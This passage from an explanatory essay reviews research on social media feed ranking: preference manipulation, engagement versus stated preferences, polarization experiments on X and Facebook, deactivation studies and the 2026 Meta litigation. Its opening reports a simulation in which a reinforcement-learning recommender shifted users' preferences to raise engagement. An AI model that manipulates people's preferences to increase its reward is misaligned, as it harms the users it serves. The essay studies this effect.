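Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement and drove users toward a single spot on the circle. Their new choices had no value by the standards they started with. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a company can't rule out preference shifts by avoiding reinforcement learning. Adding a penalty for shifts fixed most of the problem but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with unrestricted reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells attention might consider it large.

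These results show that Russell's mechanism is coherent and that standard training methods will find it when it increases reward, but not that it does so on Facebook. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings have this property. They also write that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice, so Freitas-Groff's request for evidence remains unanswered.

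### A field experiment on X

Better evidence about real people comes from X, formerly Twitter, which let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked without the company's cooperation. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could estimate the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

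Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers normally vary). This effect is modest, but it appeared after only seven weeks. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of it. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people supported or their relative warmth toward the two parties.

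Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, probably because people on the algorithmic feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them afterward. Gauthier and colleagues checked what participants would have seen on a chronological feed at the end of the study. That feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for participants who had moved to the algorithm than for those who hadn't.

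The evidence for persistence is therefore indirect. It comes mostly from people who had used the algorithm for an unknown length of time before the study. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that these people may differ in unmeasured ways from those who had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers also relied mainly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed, and 85% said they had.

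This is good evidence that a feed algorithm can change people's opinions and the accounts they choose to hear from, but much weaker evidence for Russell's explanation. X's algorithm favored posts that attracted far more likes and comments, and conservative activists did well under it. Nothing in the study indicates that the algorithm promoted those posts because they would change readers, or that readers became easier to predict. The change may be a side effect of ranking by engagement, and part of it resembles Freitas-Groff's example of the YouTube channel, since users found new accounts and kept reading them.

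The rightward direction of the shift is specific to X in 2023, and Gauthier and colleagues caution that it may depend on the platform's owner. The route through followed accounts could easily exist on Facebook, particularly now that its feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. That route was presumably narrower in 2018, when the company prioritized friends and family. An earlier experiment on Facebook found that switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, but this doesn't rule out an effect from switching it on. On X, switching the algorithm off also had no detectable effect, while switching it on did.

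### How clicks mislead a well-meaning platform

An algorithm can misread what users want without changing it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

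In the model, each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a reflective side, system 2, whose preferences count as what the user really wants. After each post, system 2 would still like to see more with probability q. The post also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, and when it does, the user moves on to the next post without thinking. System 2 can end the session only when system 1 isn't in control.

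If system 1 never took over, longer sessions would mean happier users, because users would see exactly as many posts as they wanted, 1/(1 − q) on average. With system 1 involved, they see another p/(1 − p) after they have had enough. In the following invented example, a wanted post is worth 1.5 and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere, so each wanted post brings a net gain of 0.5 and each unwanted post a loss of 1.

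| | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More satisfying feed (q = 0.857, p = 0.5) | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 |
| More compulsive feed (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

Both changes lengthen the session from six posts to eight, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, even though one makes the user better off and the other makes visiting a mistake. In the model, the user can foresee the mistake through system 2 and decides not to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly after a period in which engagement looked better than ever.

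"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy. The platform still does harm because it treats behavior as a reliable guide to preference. This partly answers LeCun's view that the trouble with social media is a matter of law and economics, since even a charity could run a feed this badly. But a charity would have less reason to continue once its users complained.

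Users could try to train the algorithm by refusing to engage with tempting posts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to ask how hard this would be. If tempting material holds someone's attention twice as long as the material they value, they have to turn it down more than half the time before the algorithm gets more engagement by offering something else. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now for a better feed later, so refusing only makes sense for people who plan far enough ahead. Shirali finds that a small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to register disinterest, makes the task much easier. Facebook's option to hide a post is one such signal.

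### What users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's algorithm misreads what users want. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each tweet came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

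Overall, Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. The political tweets that the algorithm chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so their behavior and stated preferences conflicted, at least on politics. The small overall preference for the algorithm's choices counts against the idea that engagement ranking mostly gives people what they don't want.

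Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's tweets according to that user's answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might do better.

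Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for the cause of the misreading in a Stanford-led study published in August 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, surveyed them on 19 basic values such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed generally matched their values, but the posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with those values.

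Replies seem to be the reason X's algorithm showed users posts that conflicted with their values. People mostly liked and reposted things that suited them, so the university's summary, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), is too broad when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they often went to posts that clashed with the user's values, and the algorithm gave them far more weight than likes. The researchers explain in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* that the conflict was more than four times as great for Democrats as for Republicans because Democrats objected more to the posts they answered.

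The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the pattern. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave some confirmation when he told users that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". He said X had since raised the predictor's weight fifteenfold for friends' posts, which cut the problem by an order of magnitude. Disagreeing with a post is also different from not wanting to see it. Some people value arguing with politicians they oppose, and for them a reply may be a considered choice. Milli and colleagues asked a more direct question and found a smaller discrepancy.

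This mechanism applies to Facebook better than anything else in the X research, because MSI also gave comments far more weight than likes. Facebook's formula also discounted interactions between strangers, an early version of Bier's remedy. The size of the effect on X is weak evidence of its size on Facebook, where people are connected to more friends and relatives and the company also uses surveys in its ranking.

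In a study of Facebook cited by Milli and colleagues, Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues, who defined groups by political party, found the opposite on Twitter. Correcting a misreading of what users want might therefore broaden what they see in some respects but also show them more of their own side's politics, because they say they want it.

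## Whether engagement ranking harms people

Engagement ranking could fail to match what people want, or even change what they want, without leaving them worse off. Researchers have looked for harm mostly by reordering people's feeds, which tests the ranking alone, or by paying people to leave Facebook, which tests the whole platform. The clearest evidence of harm to well-being comes from paying people to leave, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, which is the focus of the critics' argument.

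### The 2020 election experiments

The largest tests of Facebook's ranking took place around the 2020 US election, when academics and Meta altered the feeds of consenting users for three months. Each experiment had more than 23,000 participants on Facebook. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) tested a chronological feed in place of the ranked one. Of the project's other experiments, one removed reshared posts and another cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

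The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes, including affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing one. The reshare result is the most awkward for Facebook's critics, because the company's own researchers had traced much of the misinformation and toxicity in the feed to reshares.

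UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports that people with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platform and saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends, but also saw more political and untrustworthy content. A chronological feed is therefore a poor stand-in for a harmless feed. It removes both the engagement objective and whatever the ranking does to push down unreliable sources, and the effects of these two changes could offset each other.

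Small effects could also have escaped notice. A simple comparison needs about 17,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's earlier answers can reduce that number. The participants had already been using the ranked feed, perhaps for years, so switching it off might not have undone its effects, as in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X.

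In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had changed its ordinary ranking partway through the study. At the start of November 2020 it introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes to push down untrustworthy news sources, and Bagchi's team estimated that these cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to Courthouse News. The ranked feed therefore looked better on misinformation than it normally would have. In a published reply, Guess and colleagues stood by their result as a comparison with the algorithm Facebook was running at the time.

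That defense is correct, but it leaves unsupported the broader conclusion that many readers drew about social media algorithms in general. The criticism most weakens the finding about untrustworthy content. It also somewhat weakens the finding about polarization, since a cleaned-up ranked feed would differ less from a chronological one. It matters less for the other two experiments, because Facebook's software still ranked both groups' feeds and the emergency changes would have reached everyone.

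### Hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried to change only how much hostile political content people saw, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. They built a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostility toward opponents or democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post that showed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added extra flagged posts to others' for a week.

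People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), than people whose feeds stayed the same. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than their own comparison group. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1. Still, the two separate experiments agree, which makes a fluke less likely. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, by about four or five points out of 100, but the effect no longer showed up in a survey after the study.

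Hostile posts in a feed can make people more hostile, but blaming engagement ranking also requires evidence that it shows people more of these posts than they would otherwise see. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm picked angrier political tweets, which supports this. Piccardi and colleagues' data are less clear. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, and pushing the hostile posts down didn't measurably reduce engagement.

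### Five alternative rankings

Stray, by then at the Berkeley research center that Russell founded, later led a much larger experiment. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. The team chose three of the five through a competition among researchers, and randomly assigned two sevenths of participants to keep their ordinary feeds and one seventh to each alternative.

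| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
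| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected average members of both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

The software ran as a browser extension on desktop computers, so it couldn't change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use happens. The experiment lasted six months, but the rankings started on different dates in September and October, so people had been seeing them for about three or four months when they took the last survey in January 2025. 3,739 people completed that survey.

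Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues equate with reversing about two and a half years of its long-term growth in the United States. Part of the decrease came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. People's knowledge of the news didn't improve either, even when the extension put more news in their feeds.

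People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index based on questions about things like meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting content. Two of the five rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, accounted for most of this decline. The ranking that moved toxic posts down reduced polarization without significantly lowering the index, which makes it the most attractive of the five.

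The drop in polarization is small and could be due to chance. It is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the study had ten primary outcomes. If none of them had really changed, at least one would still pass that test about 40% of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar result. The extension changed all three platforms at once, so it's impossible to tell how much of the effect came from Facebook.

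### Do engagement and welfare have to conflict?

The new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's existing ranking therefore hadn't maximized the time people spent there. On X, at least, it was possible to reduce polarization without losing attention, which refutes the claim that reducing polarization and keeping attention must always conflict.

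Facebook's ranking seems better tuned for time spent than the alternative, since changing it reduced time spent by 22 seconds. Whether that loss matters depends on the company. A firm that judges every change by its own metric, as Facebook did with meaningful social interactions (MSI), might reject an improvement that lowers that metric even slightly.

But the experiment is weaker evidence that *users* would be better off. Their well-being stayed the same and their experiences got a little worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other side may be "just kind of a downer", and says the team never had a proper cycle of user testing. A company's designers could probably do better. Still, what is pleasant for users may conflict with what is good for the country, and a platform that faithfully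 served its users' preferences would face that conflict too.

### Taking Facebook away

Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). About 1,700 people took part in the main comparison. Deactivating freed roughly an hour a day and raised a well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations. People who left also knew less about the news and became less polarized on policy, though not detectably warmer toward the other party.

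Allcott and a larger team ran a bigger version of the experiment with Meta before the 2020 election and published the results on mood in 2025. Nearly 20,000 Facebook users took part. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for one week. Both effects are small, but they are averages, and the effects may be larger for some people.

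Facebook opened to US colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) used hundreds of thousands of survey responses to compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, around a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The researchers think this was mainly because students compared themselves unfavorably with others.

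Meta also studied the effects of leaving Facebook. In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, its researchers and the survey company Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. Reuters reported this in November 2025 from a court filing by school districts suing the company. According to the filing, Meta told staff that negative media coverage had tainted the results, although some employees defended them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

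Meta's objection has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and after years of bad press they may expect to feel better. Both of Allcott's experiments have the same weakness. But Meta could have published the study with that caveat, and the much larger experiment it later helped to run found an effect in the same direction.

None of these studies isolates the effect of ranking. Someone who deactivates Facebook loses the ranked feed, but also friends' photos, groups, notifications and an hour of scrolling, and any of these losses could explain a better mood. The college study's data end in 2008, before Facebook began ordering the feed by popularity, so engagement ranking can't explain that study's results.

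Ranking could still do harm by keeping people on Facebook longer. The chronological feed substantially cut the time people spent there, and deactivating Facebook made people slightly happier, so engagement ranking may make them slightly less happy. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes the extra time is about as bad for people as the rest of their time on Facebook, which the deactivation studies don't test.

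### Effects that reach everyone

Experiments that change the feeds of individual users can miss harm that ranking does to everyone, however large the sample. Suppose that ranking by comments led every political party to attack its opponents harder, and that this made all voters five degrees colder toward the other side. If researchers then gave half of their participants a different feed, the parties would keep writing the same attacks, which would reach both halves through their feeds, the news and conversation. Both halves would stay close to five degrees colder, so the experiment would find little or no difference between them.

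According to the leaked documents, Polish parties told Facebook that they had become more negative to suit the ranking. If such claims are right, the 2020 experiments could have measured everything correctly and still missed the main harm. But this argument can explain away any null result, so it needs separate evidence, and the parties' accounts provide little.

Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to do more good if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because publishers and politicians would write for the new algorithm and less polarized users would share less polarizing material. Both effects are plausible, but Goodhart's law applies here too. During the experiment, publishers had no reason to write posts that would fool a classifier for compassion or reasoning. If the rankings ordered billions of feeds, many publishers would try, and the scores might become no more meaningful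 than a count of comments.

To measure these effects, researchers would need a platform to change its ranking in some countries or regions but not others, and would then have to track both publishers and readers. The college study comes closest to this design because whole campuses gained access to Facebook together, but it measured the effects of Facebook's arrival rather than of a change in ranking.

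### The 2026 verdict and settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a woman, now 20, who said she became addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). On August 26 Meta settled separate claims by 47 states, without admitting wrongdoing. It will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on whether its rivals agree to similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the deal that day, although Fortune's *Meta's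 $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) still described approval as pending two days later. The settlement requires Meta to offer teenagers a chronological feed instead of one ranked for them personally, but they must switch it on themselves and it covers only the home feed, according to an expert quoted by Jackson (2026) in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*.

These cases don't settle whether engagement is a harmful objective for a feed. US law shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post, and the lawyers in Los Angeles concentrated on design features such as autoplay. A jury can decide that autoplay harmed one young user without judging how Facebook weighs comments against likes. The states' case addressed the question more directly. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used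 its products even when this hurt them, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). But the settlement ended the trial before a jury could consider that testimony.

The chronological option might eventually provide some evidence about how ranking affects teenagers, but those who choose it will differ from those who don't, and the public may never see the data. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, said the states will apparently have to keep the independent auditor's reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).
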